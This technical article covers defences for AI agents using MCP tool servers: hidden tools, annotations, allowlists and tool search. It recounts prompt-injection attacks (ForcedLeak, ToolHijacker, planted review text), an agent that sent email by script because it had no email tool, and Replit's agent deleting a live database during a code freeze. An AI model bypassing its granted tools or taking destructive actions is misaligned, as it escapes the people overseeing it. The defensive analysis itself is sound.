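The arguments have to be valid because the error code for an unknown tool, -32602, also covers invalid arguments. A tester who called `run_query` without a query could mistake the error for a refusal. Even with valid arguments, the database is better evidence than the reply, since a faulty source could delete an order and then report an error.

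A refusal can also lead a test program to switch credentials. Under the Model Context Protocol, a host that acts for a user should request a new token with more scopes when a source replies that its token lacks one. A test program that did this automatically would repeat the call with a more powerful credential than the one being tested, so the developers should turn off these automatic requests.

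The order of the calls also matters, so the developers should run the support calls on a freshly started copy, make the manager's calls, and then run the support calls again. If the source rejects `delete_order` the first time but runs it the second time, it is reusing the manager's permission.

For the support credential, the results might look like this:

| Action | Listed | Expected | Result |
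|---|---|---|---|
| The six listed tools | yes | runs | runs |
| `delete_order` | no | refusal | refusal, and the order is still there |
| `run_query` | no | refusal | returns customer records |

The developers expected two refusals and got one, so `run_query` is a hidden tool. They should next test what it can do by using it to read a table unrelated to orders, change an invented address and delete an invented order. If the deletion works, the support credential can delete orders despite the refusal in the row above.

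If nobody needs `run_query`, the developers can remove it. If the maintenance program uses it, they can require a scope that only this program holds and check for it on every call. Adding `run_query` to the support team's list would also remove the mismatch, but it would give every support agent database access, which is probably worse. After the fix, the developers should repeat the whole test, because a change to the permission code could affect other tools.

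The test is much less conclusive for general tools such as `run_query`. A few queries can show that the tool is dangerous, but no set of queries can cover everything a query language can express. If the retailer keeps the tool, it should review the permissions of the database account behind it, which limit what any query can do. The test also covers only the settings of the test copy, so it could miss a tool that a debugging option enables only in the live source.

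### What an outside customer can establish

A company that uses someone else's source has no inventory of that source's tools to start from. It can request the tool list with each of its credentials and compare the results. It can also look for tools that appear in the vendor's documentation or an older list but not in the current one. With the vendor's permission, it can call those tools on a test account. If one runs, the company has found a hidden tool.

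A refusal is much weaker evidence. It covers only one name and one credential at one time, and there may be other hidden tools whose names the customer doesn't know. The refusal may not reveal whether the tool exists. Salapa's gateway returns the same 403 error for a forbidden tool and for one that isn't in its catalogue. OpenPort recommends removing details from error messages so that callers don't learn the names of privileged tools. This protects the vendor's system but makes an honest customer's audit harder.

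Trying every possible tool name is impractical. The Model Context Protocol recommends a set of 65 characters for tool names, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁶ names of nine characters, the length of `run_query`. At 100 calls a second, testing them all would take more than six million years. Trying a list of likely words would be quicker and might well find `run_query`, but it can't rule out other unlisted tools. Sources must also limit how often callers use their tools, and a vendor could reasonably treat such a search as an attack.

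The customer therefore can't confirm that a tool list is complete. It can ask the vendor for the results of an inventory test, including the names of the credentials and the version of the source, or pay an auditor who is allowed to read the code. The customer can also ask for a credential with fewer permissions. If the vendor's database rejects all changes made with that credential, a hidden tool that relies on it can't delete an order.

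### When leaving a tool out is good practice

A short tool list is often a sign of careful design. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program should have only the permissions it needs. A list that matches those permissions keeps the model from trying calls that would fail and gives an attacker less information. Zhu and colleagues count the exposure of privileged tool names as a threat in itself, so OpenPort forbids the gateway from listing tools the caller may not use.

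The Agentic AI Foundation reports, for example, that GitHub's system for automated agent workflows runs its MCP source in read-only mode and uses an allowlist in a gateway to decide which tools an agent can see. Changes go through a separate job with its own permission controls. Even if an agent knew about the tools missing from its list, it couldn't use them to change GitHub's data, because the source it can reach is read-only.

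The retailer's source likewise rejects calls to `delete_order`, so an auditor shouldn't report its absence from the tool list as a fault. But the developers only left `run_query` off the list and didn't make the source reject calls to it, so the support agent could access the whole database if it ever came across the name.

### Agents with a shell or a browser

Some agents can also run commands in a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system, or use a browser in which the user has already signed in. No tool list describes everything such an agent can do. *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, a blog post by the developer bengreenberg, describes an employee of an unnamed company who wanted an agent to send an email, although the company had not given it an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access. A gateway for MCP tools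 would not have detected this, because the message never passed through it. The mail service received the message and could have blocked it if it could distinguish the agent's access from the employee's.

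## Deciding what to take on trust and enforcing the rest

Even after reading the definitions and testing the tools, the retailer has to take some of the source's claims on trust. Its administrator decides which claims the host may act on and which limits the host should enforce regardless of what the source's developers have written. This choice arises most directly with annotations, because a host can act on them without anyone reading them.

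### Four labels and their defaults

MCP introduced annotations in its March 2025 version. Besides a display title, a source can publish four true-or-false labels for each tool. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained them in a blog post in March 2026:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive rather than only add something | true |
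| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may delete data, have further effects each time the host repeats a call, and exchange information with unknown parties.

In the `orders` source, `update_address` is destructive because it overwrites the old address, but repeating the call does no further harm. With `refund_order`, however, the customer may get the money twice if the connection drops before the reply arrives and the host tries again.

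`openWorldHint` is the hardest to interpret, since "outside" can mean outside the company's network or outside the computer. Outreach, which makes sales software, sets it to true for all its tools, and its *Tool Annotations* explains that they all reach Outreach's own backend. By that standard, every tool in `orders` would be open-world too, and the label would no longer help a host identify the tools that bring in text from strangers.

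### The dispute over untrusted labels

When MCP's developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if hosts could trust them, but asked what a host could do with one it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer answered that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted sources, even the title. The final specification is a compromise. It calls every annotation a hint, requires hosts to distrust hints from untrusted sources, and leaves each host to decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, in the official TypeScript SDK documentation, is closer to Hosmer's position and says hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted source.

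The maintainers' March 2026 post defends hints as one input among several. A company that runs its own sources can use hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A program that enforces company policy can combine them with other evidence, so they needn't be perfectly reliable. The post concedes that hints don't help the model resist planted instructions, and that a source can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

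The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore distinguish a hint from a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some sources get it wrong. If a label is useful only when it is true, its supporters want a contract, and something other than the label has to enforce it, such as the source's permission checks or the environment the tool runs in.

This distinction counts against the existing `readOnlyHint`, because a host that skips a confirmation based on that hint is relying on it being true. The maintainers accept this and say that a host has no basis for acting on the hint when it comes from an untrusted source.

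The cautious defaults also support Hosmer's position. The values that differ from the defaults are "read-only", "not destructive", "safe to repeat" and "closed", and each gives the host a reason to be less careful. A host that already assumes the worst gains nothing from a value that matches the default, so it loses no protection by ignoring labels from strangers, though it will show more prompts. The labels are more useful to a host that doesn't follow the defaults, because an accurate "destructive" label may then produce a warning the user would otherwise not see. The maintainers report that hosts vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

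They disagree with Hosmer about the title, which they consider useful even from an untrusted source because the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems right for a menu, but on an approval screen that shows little besides the title, an employee could approve a refund labeled "Look up an order".

Most hosts treat a source as trusted once someone installs it. An employee who installs a source to try it out may therefore also be accepting its claim that no confirmation is necessary.

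### What became of the proposals for more labels

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote proposal 1913, which covered trust and sensitivity. Proposal 1984 covered governance and the user interface. The other three proposed one label each: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

None of the five proposals had become part of the protocol by late November. A 28 November copy of the Model Context Protocol index of proposals lists none of them as accepted or final. It does list server cards as final, which supports Lumar's account of that change. An interest group formed in April to study annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists only proposals 1913 and 1984 on the group's first agenda, both as drafts. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. In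 late November, the Model Context Protocol page for the group still listed basic questions as open, including whether annotations should apply to a tool's results as well as its definition.

The missing proposals may have been closed because they didn't find sponsors in time. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant and the maintainers close it, but its author can revive it by finding a sponsor. The protocol's roadmap doesn't include new behavioural labels among its planned work, although it allows for unlisted additions. Host developers should probably plan for the existing four labels until at least 30 March 2027, when the next specification is due.

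### A rule for relying on a label

The administrator can ask what the host would do differently because of a label, and what would happen if the label were false. If a false label would cause only a little inconvenience, the host can accept the label from anyone. If it would remove a confirmation or open access to data, the host needs a trusted publisher or an independent way to enforce the claim.

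| Label | What the host might do | Result if the label is false | Accept from a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Show it in a menu | A confusing menu | Yes |
| "Destructive" | Show a warning | An unnecessary warning | Yes |
| "Read-only" | Skip the confirmation | A change nobody approved | No |
| "Safe to repeat" | Retry after a lost connection | A second refund | No |
| "Closed" | Check the result less carefully | A stranger's instructions pass as company data | No |

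The retailer should trust only publishers whose identity it has confirmed and whom it has a reason to believe, such as its own developers or a vendor with a contract and an audit. Such trust is still weaker than enforcement because honest developers make mistakes. Shi and colleagues found many inaccurate descriptions with no sign that anyone meant harm. If the retailer gives `get_order` a read-only database account, the tool can't change an order through that account, whatever its label.

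A host may need to ask for confirmation even when a tool is accurately labeled read-only. Outreach describes its read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve", which may be reasonable for many of them. But `list_customers` is also read-only, and a host that approved it automatically could put the retailer's whole customer list into the model's input. The administrator should record separately whether a tool changes data and whether it reads data that needs protection.

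### Admitting a source

The retailer can begin enforcement before the first call by deciding which sources the host may use. An encrypted web connection can confirm that the host has reached the address it asked for, and a login can confirm that the employee may use the source. Neither shows that the retailer has approved the source for its customers' data.

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a check for this. The source publishes a short signed document that gives its identity and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The host keeps its own list of trusted signing keys and the levels each key may approve. Before using the source, the host works through these steps and refuses at the first failure:

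1. Download the document and check that it is meant for an MCP source.
2. Check that it has a signature and names the key that made it.
3. Find that key on the host's own list and check that it hasn't expired.
4. Check that the key's owner may approve the level in the document.
5. Verify the signature, which fails if anyone has changed the signed contents.
6. Compare the approved level with the level this connection needs.
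7. If the document names particular web hosts, check that the source is running on one of them.

The comparison in step 6 is between two numbers. A source at level *s* may handle data at level *r* if

```
rank(s) ≥ rank(r)
```

Suppose the retailer ranks public data 0, internal data 1 and confidential data 2, and treats customers' addresses as confidential. If the courier's document approves it only for internal data, the host refuses to connect, because 1 is less than 2. Changing "internal" to "confidential" in the document would break the signature. The courier could sign a new document itself, but the host would reject it because the courier's key isn't on its list.

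As with a signed Agent Card, passing these checks doesn't make the source's tool descriptions true.

Few hosts could use the full procedure today, because public sources don't publish such documents. Metere started with Google's source for Gmail, which has none. When the document is missing, the system skips the download and uses a file signed on the host's side that names the source and its permitted tools. The remit of the Model Context Protocol security group covers server admission, but host developers can't yet rely on a common format.

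Metere's company, Enclawed, sells the system, and Metere ran the evaluation. A language model generated 27,025 different tool names that weren't on the allowlist and 14,378 forged documents, and the system refused them all. These refusals were to be expected, because the program accepts only exact matches to names on the list and the model had no trusted key to sign documents with. The tests are good evidence that the code follows its rules, but they don't measure how many real attacks it would prevent or how much useful work it would block. They also uncovered a fault in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a valid document came from the right web host.

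### A closed list of tools for each source

Admitting a source shouldn't give the agent every tool the source offers. Metere keeps a separate allowlist for each source and checks it on every call, before anything leaves the host:

```
when the model requests tool t from source s:
    if s is not an admitted source, refuse
    if t is not in allowed(s), refuse and record the attempt
    otherwise apply the confirmation rules
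```

For `orders`, `allowed(s)` contains `search_orders`, `get_order`, `update_address` and `refund_order`. A list of forbidden tools would be much weaker, because the administrator can't forbid a tool they don't know about. The allowlist blocks `run_query` even if the retailer never learns it exists.

| Fault | Stopped by the allowlist? |
|---|---|
| The model finds the name `run_query` in an old document and requests it | Yes |
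| Planted instructions lead the model to request `export_report` | Yes |
| The source's developers add a tool overnight | Yes, until someone approves it |
| `get_order` also sends the address to an advertising company | No |
| `refund_order` reads an amount in euros as cents | No |
| The model puts the wrong street into `update_address` | No |
| Another program calls `run_query` with the support credential | No |

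Blocking `export_report` also stops its code from sending an undisclosed copy outside the company, at least for calls from this agent. Metere acknowledges that the design doesn't cover an approved source that misbehaves within its permitted tools.

An allowlist of tool names also doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes. An agent allowed to call `refund_order` can refund €5 or €5,000. The host can add its own limit, for example by refusing refunds above €100 and sending them to a manager.

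### Confirmation and network limits

Confirmation can catch some mistakes that get past the allowlist. The specification recommends asking the user before sensitive operations and showing the tool's inputs first. If the model puts the wrong street into `update_address`, an employee who sees the order number, the old address and the new one has a fair chance of noticing. The host has to look up the old address beforehand, since the call contains only the new one.

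The administrator should choose which tools need confirmation, based on the retailer's own review. If the host relied on the source's labels instead, a source could turn off confirmation for its own tools. Confirmation also can't reveal what a tool's code does, so an employee could check every argument to `get_order` and still not know about the advertising company.

A sandbox and network limits could stop that disclosure. If the retailer runs `orders` in a container that can connect only to the order database and the payment company, the tool's attempt to reach the advertiser fails. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend such controls for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. The same network rule would stop `export_report` from sending its undisclosed copy if someone later added that tool to the allowlist.

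If a vendor runs `orders` on its own computers, the retailer can't impose these limits, but it can reduce the loss by giving the vendor less data.

The list of permitted destinations also needs to be kept up to date. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes an incident called ForcedLeak, which involved an agent made by the business software company Salesforce. Someone submitted malicious instructions through a public web form, which saved them as an ordinary customer record. When an employee asked the agent to process the record, the agent sent private data to a web domain that the network limit still allowed because Salesforce's list of permitted destinations was out of date.

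### When safe tools become dangerous together

The ForcedLeak agent had what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Someone who controls the untrusted content may be able to get such an agent to read private data and send it out, even if every tool involved has an accurate description and works as its developers intended.

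Suppose the retailer connects its agent to two more sources, one for product reviews and one for email:

| Tool | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.search_orders` | yes | no | no |
| `reviews.read_review` | no | yes | no |
| `mail.send_email` | no | no | yes |

An agent with only two of these tools lacks one of the three conditions. For example, it could read reviews and send emails but would have no customer orders to disclose. If it has all three, an employee might ask it to answer a review, and a prompt injection in that review could lead it to look up other customers' orders and email them to a stranger. A reviewer who approved the three tools on different days could create this danger even if each decision was right on its own.

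The tools can all come from the same source. If customers can write delivery notes, `search_orders` returns both private data and text from strangers, so adding `send_email` is enough. A web search tool may also meet two conditions, since it returns text from strangers and sends the search terms to an outside company.

To control the combination, the host can keep a record of what has entered the conversation:

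```
after each call to tool t:
    private   = private   or ReadsPrivate(t)
    untrusted = untrusted or ReadsUntrusted(t)

before each call to tool t:
    if SendsOut(t) and private and untrusted:
        ask an employee, or refuse
```

Both values start as false, and once either becomes true it stays true until the conversation ends. In the example, `read_review` sets `untrusted` to true and `search_orders` sets `private` to true, so the host asks before sending the email. If an employee asks the agent to email a customer about a late parcel and the agent hasn't read a review in that conversation, the email goes out without an extra prompt. The record has to cover everything in the model's input, including text the employee pastes in, or the rule will miss cases.

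MCP's current labels don't give the information this rule needs. No label marks private data, and `openWorldHint` covers both reading strangers' text and sending data out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a possible `egressHint` that would mark only tools that can send data out. It also describes how proposal 1913 would attach labels to results and carry them through a session, during which the sensitivity level could rise but never fall. Until something like this becomes standard, the retailer has to fill in the three columns itself. Even then, the host shouldn't accept a stranger's claim that a tool sends nothing out without enforcing it, because accepting the claim would remove a check.

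Dangerous combinations may be common. Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP sources and skills. According to Help Net Security, half of the MCP sources that could communicate externally also had access to sensitive data and untrusted input in the same set of tools. The figure is only a rough guide, because Noma sells protection against such risks and the news report doesn't explain how Noma classified each tool. The figure also excludes combinations that arise when a user connects several sources.

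An agent can do serious damage without meeting all three conditions. Help Net Security describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything. No attacker or theft was involved. Requiring confirmation for deletions, or giving the agent an account that couldn't delete, would have been more relevant than tracking private data.

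### What these limits cost

Someone has to maintain the allowlist. Reviewing four tools for `orders` takes little time, but Noma reports that a typical large company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Each tool needs an owner who can explain why the agent has it and who will remove it when it is no longer needed. Otherwise, unneeded tools will gradually accumulate on the list.

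The host will also block some useful work. An employee contacting every customer affected by a product recall needs `list_customers`, but the host will refuse it. The retailer should have a quick way to grant the tool for that task and revoke it afterward. Otherwise, employees may work around the restriction, like the agent that sent email through a script because it had no email tool.

Prompts take time and attention. Suppose 40 employees each generate 100 tool calls a day, five of which change an address or issue a refund, and each prompt takes ten seconds:

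```
confirm every call      40 × 100 = 4,000 prompts    ≈ 11 hours a day
confirm only changes    40 × 5   =   200 prompts    ≈ 33 minutes a day
```

Most of the extra 3,800 prompts would be for harmless lookups, and they would make people more likely to approve prompts without reading them, a risk Huang, Huang and Milani Fard warned about. Requiring confirmation only for changes could therefore protect the retailer better, provided that other controls limit what the lookups can reach.

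Developers disagree about how far to take this. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe one group that builds autonomous agents, dislikes confirmations and prefers sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than MCP has. A sandbox suits a coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a project. It helps less with `refund_order`, because the tool has to reach the real payment company to work, and network rules can't block mistaken refunds while allowing correct ones.

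### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fifth revision of its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, in 2020, before MCP existed. Metere connects several of its controls to agents. AC-3 and AC-6 cover enforcing access rules and giving each user or program only the access it needs, which corresponds to the allowlist. AC-4 covers the flow of information between levels of sensitivity. AU-2 and AU-9 cover recording events and protecting the records.

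Metere argues that an organization can't meet any of these controls if its host doesn't distinguish between sources or limit their tools. This goes too far for a company that runs its own sources, because a source such as `orders` could enforce permissions and keep records itself. The argument is stronger when another company runs the source, because the host may then be the only place the retailer can apply its rules.

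Metere uses a hash chain for the records, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the later codes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes, so the retailer should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't change it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "excessive agency" as LLM06 in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models. Noma builds on that entry and recommends limiting three things: what an agent can do, how much it decides alone, and whose permissions it uses. According to Help Net Security, the resulting advice includes allowlists, narrow tools instead of broad ones, and human approval for irreversible actions. The reasoning is that a company can't keep every malicious instruction away from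 its agents but can limit the damage one causes. This fits David C's warning that nobody may ever be able to rule out prompt injection.

The retailer's support team uses one shared credential for its agents, so an agent that follows a planted instruction has the whole team's access, and the source's log can't show which employee's session was involved. Noma recommends a credential that belongs to one user, covers only the task and expires. If each employee had a separate credential that expired at the end of the shift, a stolen one would stop working then, and the log would show whose it was.

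## Choosing which tools the model sees

An allowlist determines which tools the agent may call, but the host still has to decide which of their definitions to put in the model's input. It can include the definitions of all four allowed tools from `orders`. If a company has hundreds of tools, their definitions would fill much of the input, so many hosts now leave most of them out and let the model search for them. This saves tokens and often improves accuracy, but the search may miss a tool the task needs.

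### What it costs to load everything

Tool definitions take up space in a model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can process at once, and leave less room for the conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave an example in which 58 tool definitions from five sources took up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic had seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that PayPal's definitions used 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, before a user had typed anything. Model providers can store the processed form of repeated text, which makes it cheaper to send again but doesn't free any space in the window.

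Models also make more mistakes when they have more tools to choose from. Anthropic found that models most often failed by choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong arguments, especially when tools had similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model with every definition loaded picked the right tool 92.4% of the time when it had 15 tools and 78.2% when it had 640. With 752 or more of Alibaba Cloud's tools, the definitions no longer fit in the context window.

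Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, compared four gateways that load everything with three that make the model search. They gave agents 150 ordinary tasks and added up to 1,500 real but irrelevant tool definitions. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the gateways of each kind:

| Model and method | No extra tools | 1,500 extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, everything loaded | 87.2% | 83.3% |
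| GPT-5.4, search | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1, everything loaded | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, search | 47.5% | 42.0% |

The researchers ran each test once, so the gaps of about two points for GPT-5.4 could be chance. GPT-5.1 did better by a much larger margin with every tool loaded, even with 1,500 extra tools, because the weaker model was bad at searching. The researchers also removed extra tools that resembled the ones a task needed. A real company has many similar tools, so the test may understate the errors they cause.

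The savings are much clearer. With GPT-5.4, the extra tools raised the average from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn when the gateway loaded everything, but only from 9,100 to 12,600 with search. Without the extra tools, search was slower than loading everything, at 30.1 seconds per task compared with 20.8. With all 1,500, it was faster, at 38.7 seconds compared with 64.1.

Anthropic reported that tool search cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. Accuracy on its internal tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that tool search used 47% fewer tokens with the same accuracy on 250 tasks with 36 MCP sources. Both companies sell the feature they tested. Their figures suggest that search improves accuracy less as models get better at handling long lists of tools, though the companies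 used different tests.

### How tool search works

Suppose the retailer's agent now has 400 tools from a dozen sources, and an employee writes, "She wants her money back for order 48213." A typical search goes through these steps:

1. Before any conversation, a search program indexes the tools. It stores the text of each definition and calculates an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
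2. The model realizes that it needs a tool and writes a query, such as "refund a customer's order".
3. The program ranks the tools by keywords. A common formula, BM25, gives a higher score to definitions that contain the query's words, especially rare ones.
4. It also ranks them by meaning, by comparing the query's embedding with those of the tools. This can connect "money back" with `refund_order` even though they share no words.
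5. The program merges the two rankings and adds the top few definitions to the model's input.
6. The model picks one of these tools and requests a call as usual.

PayPal's system merges the rankings with a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

```
score(t) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank of t) + 1 / (60 + meaning rank of t)
```

A tool that ranks second by keywords and tenth by meaning scores 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.030. A tool that ranks first by meaning but is missing from the keyword results scores only 1/61, or about 0.016. The method therefore favours tools that appear in both rankings. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, a combined search led the model to the right tool 81.6% of the time among 3,616 tools, compared with 72.1% for a search by meaning alone.

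Products differ in what the model sees before it searches. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that for a whole MCP source, the model initially sees only the source's name and description. If the description of `orders` mentioned only looking up orders, a model might not search there for a refund tool. For a separate function, the model initially sees the function's name and description, and the search adds little more than the input schema.

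### SCOUT, a full design

PayPal's system, SCOUT, gives agents access to more than 2,000 tools through one gateway. When a host requests the tool list, the gateway returns only two tools, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. In the retailer's case, the model would first call `tool_search` with its query and get back up to five definitions. It would then send the refund through `execute_tool`:

```json
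{
  "name": "execute_tool",
  "arguments": {
    "tool_name": "orders_refund_order",
    "server_name": "orders",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "48213", "amount": 30 }
  }
}
```

The gateway forwards the call to the right source. Because both tools are ordinary MCP tools, the host needs no changes. Saha and colleagues used SCOUT with six hosts, including Claude Code and ChatGPT.

SCOUT indexes each tool's name, description and inputs, along with the name and description of its source. To return five tools, it takes the top 15 from each ranking and merges them. If the embedding service fails, SCOUT searches by keywords only. If the whole index is missing, the gateway gives the host the full tool list.

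SCOUT reduced the tool definitions loaded at the start from 140,200 tokens to 1,300. In a small test, the results of one search added about 2,500 tokens, so a conversation with several searches saves somewhat less than the reported 99%.

The researchers tested the search with 49 queries, 45 of which had a suitable tool in the catalogue. They report that the first result was right for 84.8% of those 45, counting partial matches, and that the first five results included a right tool for 95.6%. The 84.8% figure can't be correct, because it is higher than the results for both groups of queries it combines: 84.6% for the original 13 and 75.6% for 33 harder ones added later. Their weighted average is about 78%. The top-five figure is consistent with the results for its two groups.

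Shared words caused one mistake: for a query about scheduling a calendar meeting and sending invitations, the search ranked `respond_to_meeting` first and the correct tool, `create_event`, second. The test measured whether the search found a suitable tool, not how often agents finished their work. SCOUT's designers also wanted 95% of searches to finish within 500 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 936 milliseconds.

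Saha and colleagues acknowledge that tools with poor descriptions may rarely appear in SCOUT's results, and that SCOUT has no way to detect this. It doesn't learn from successful calls, and a changed definition can take up to 15 minutes to reach the index. The caller must also choose how many results to request, and SCOUT gives no guidance on how many a task needs.

### Three ways to choose

| | Load everything | Fixed set per task | Search on demand |
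|---|---|---|---|
| Works best for | A few tools | Repetitive work | Many tools and varied requests |
| Size of the model's input | Grows with every tool | Small and predictable | Small, but grows with each search |
| Typical failure | The model picks the wrong tool | The task needs a tool outside the set | The search misses a tool |
| How to find out what the model saw | Read the tool list | Read the host's settings | Read a log of each search |

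Anthropic recommends tool search when there are ten or more tools or when their definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, and expects little benefit with fewer than ten tools. The retailer should therefore load all four allowed tools if `orders` is its only source, or give the model a fixed set, such as `search_orders` and `get_order` for questions about late parcels.

A well-chosen set of tools can work much better than tools picked by a search. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, ran an agent on 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent completed 46 tasks when it had exactly the tools each needed, and 23 when it had 16 tools chosen by a search program. An administrator can't know the exact tools for every task in advance, so 46 is a best case for a set chosen by hand.

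The approaches also work well together. Anthropic suggests always loading the three to five most-used tools and letting the model search for the rest. The retailer's agent would then have `get_order` in every conversation without having to search for it.

### When the search misses a tool

Many tasks need several tools. To refund an order that never arrived, the agent may need `get_order`, the courier's tracking tool and `refund_order`. If a search finds each one 90% of the time, and the chances are independent, it finds all three with probability

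```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
```

or about 73%. For a task that needs six tools, the figure is 53%.

Zhang measured this with 7,961 queries from ToolRet, a public benchmark for tool search. The next table shows results for one small embedding model that returned ten tools per query. The last column is calculated from the second, assuming independence.

| Tools needed | Average share found | All found | All found, if independent |
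|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 42.6% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 16.9% | 10.3% |

The search found complete sets of tools more often than it would have if the chances of finding each tool were independent, probably because the tools are all easy to find for some queries and all hard to find for others. But it found individual tools much less than 90% of the time, so the overall result is far worse than in the retailer's example. Larger embedding models do better on this benchmark.

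The AppWorld queries were harder still, with a median of six tools needed per query. Even with 16 results, no untrained method limited to one language model call found all the tools for more than 10% of the queries. A search program that Zhang trained on 90 example requests found them all for 32.8% of the queries. A language model that browsed the catalogue step by step did so for 30.1%, but it typically took 31 model calls and five minutes per query.

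Missing tools accounted for most of the failed tasks. In the 60-task experiment, the trained search found all the tools needed for 21 tasks, and the agent completed all 21. It completed only two of the other 39, but could do 26 of them when it had the right tools. The agent couldn't search again in this experiment, but an agent using SCOUT can, so it may find some of the tools that its first search missed.

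It can be hard for an employee to recognize when a search has missed a tool that exists. If the agent says it has no tool for refunds after one failed search, the employee may conclude that the company's systems don't have one. The host can instruct the model to try different words first, and then to report that its search found nothing.

The agent may also use a worse tool instead. SCOUT removes a source's tools from the index after repeated connection failures. If it removed the courier's tools, the agent might rely on an old delivery status from `get_order` and refund a parcel that arrived that morning. In other cases, the agent keeps trying. Across Zhang's 60 tasks, it took a median of 32 steps when given the search results, compared with 19 when given the right tools, and used about twice as many input tokens.

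A miss is more serious if the missing tool is the safer one. Suppose `orders` gains a `preview_refund` tool that shows the amount and the recipient without paying anything. A search for "refund" might return only `refund_order`, and the model would have no sign that a preview existed. The method that browsed the catalogue returned 241 incomplete results, and in 162 of them the main problem was that it found a tool but missed another that supplied the first tool's inputs.

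The retailer's developers can avoid relying on the search here by making `refund_order` require a number that only `preview_refund` issues. The source can then reject any refund that hasn't been previewed.

### Unloaded tools can still run

Leaving a tool's definition out of the model's input doesn't always stop the model from calling it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which a model can call an MCP tool by its full name without searching for it first, and the host then loads the tool automatically. OpenAI's documentation describes a stricter rule, under which the model can't use a tool until the search has loaded it. An administrator has to check which rule their host follows.

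Models sometimes try to call tools they haven't been given. In half of Zhang's 60 runs with search results, the agent got at least one error for calling an action outside its set. AppWorld refused these calls, but a real source might accept them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often failed to follow one gateway's search steps and instead called tools it had made up, which helped reduce its success rate to 23.3%.

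SCOUT's tool descriptions include an instruction never to guess a tool name. A model can fail to follow it, so it offers much less protection than a check in the gateway. If the support agent must not export reports, the host or gateway has to block calls to `export_report`. Removing the tool from the search index isn't enough, because the model could still guess its name or see it in the full list that SCOUT falls back on when the index is missing.

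In a design like SCOUT, every action reaches the host as a call to `execute_tool`, whether it looks up an order or refunds one. An allowlist or confirmation rule that checks only that name would treat lookups and refunds alike. The host should therefore check the `tool_name` inside the call, or the gateway should apply the same rules itself.

### Wording that wins the choice

Faghih and colleagues measured how much editing a tool's description can shift a model's choice. For each request, which needed only one tool, they gave the model two copies of that tool with the same function and inputs, but edited the description of one. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the copies, and counted how often the model used each copy correctly.

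Adding one sentence of praise to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. Combining edits raised this to more than eleven times. Across ten models, copies with assertive claims had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the originals. Claims that the tool was actively maintained had a smaller effect, with rates of 61.8% for the edited copies and 30.5% for the originals.

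The order of the tools mattered too. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. A host that always lists its sources alphabetically could therefore give some of them an unintended advantage. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

An attacker can target both the search for tools and the model's choice among the results. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents an attack called ToolHijacker and tests it on eight language models and four search methods. On the MetaTool benchmark, the search returned the attacker's tool every time, and GPT-4o chose it in 96.43% of cases, even though the researchers had prepared the tool's description using a different model. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train models to resist planted instructions,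 failed to stop the attack.

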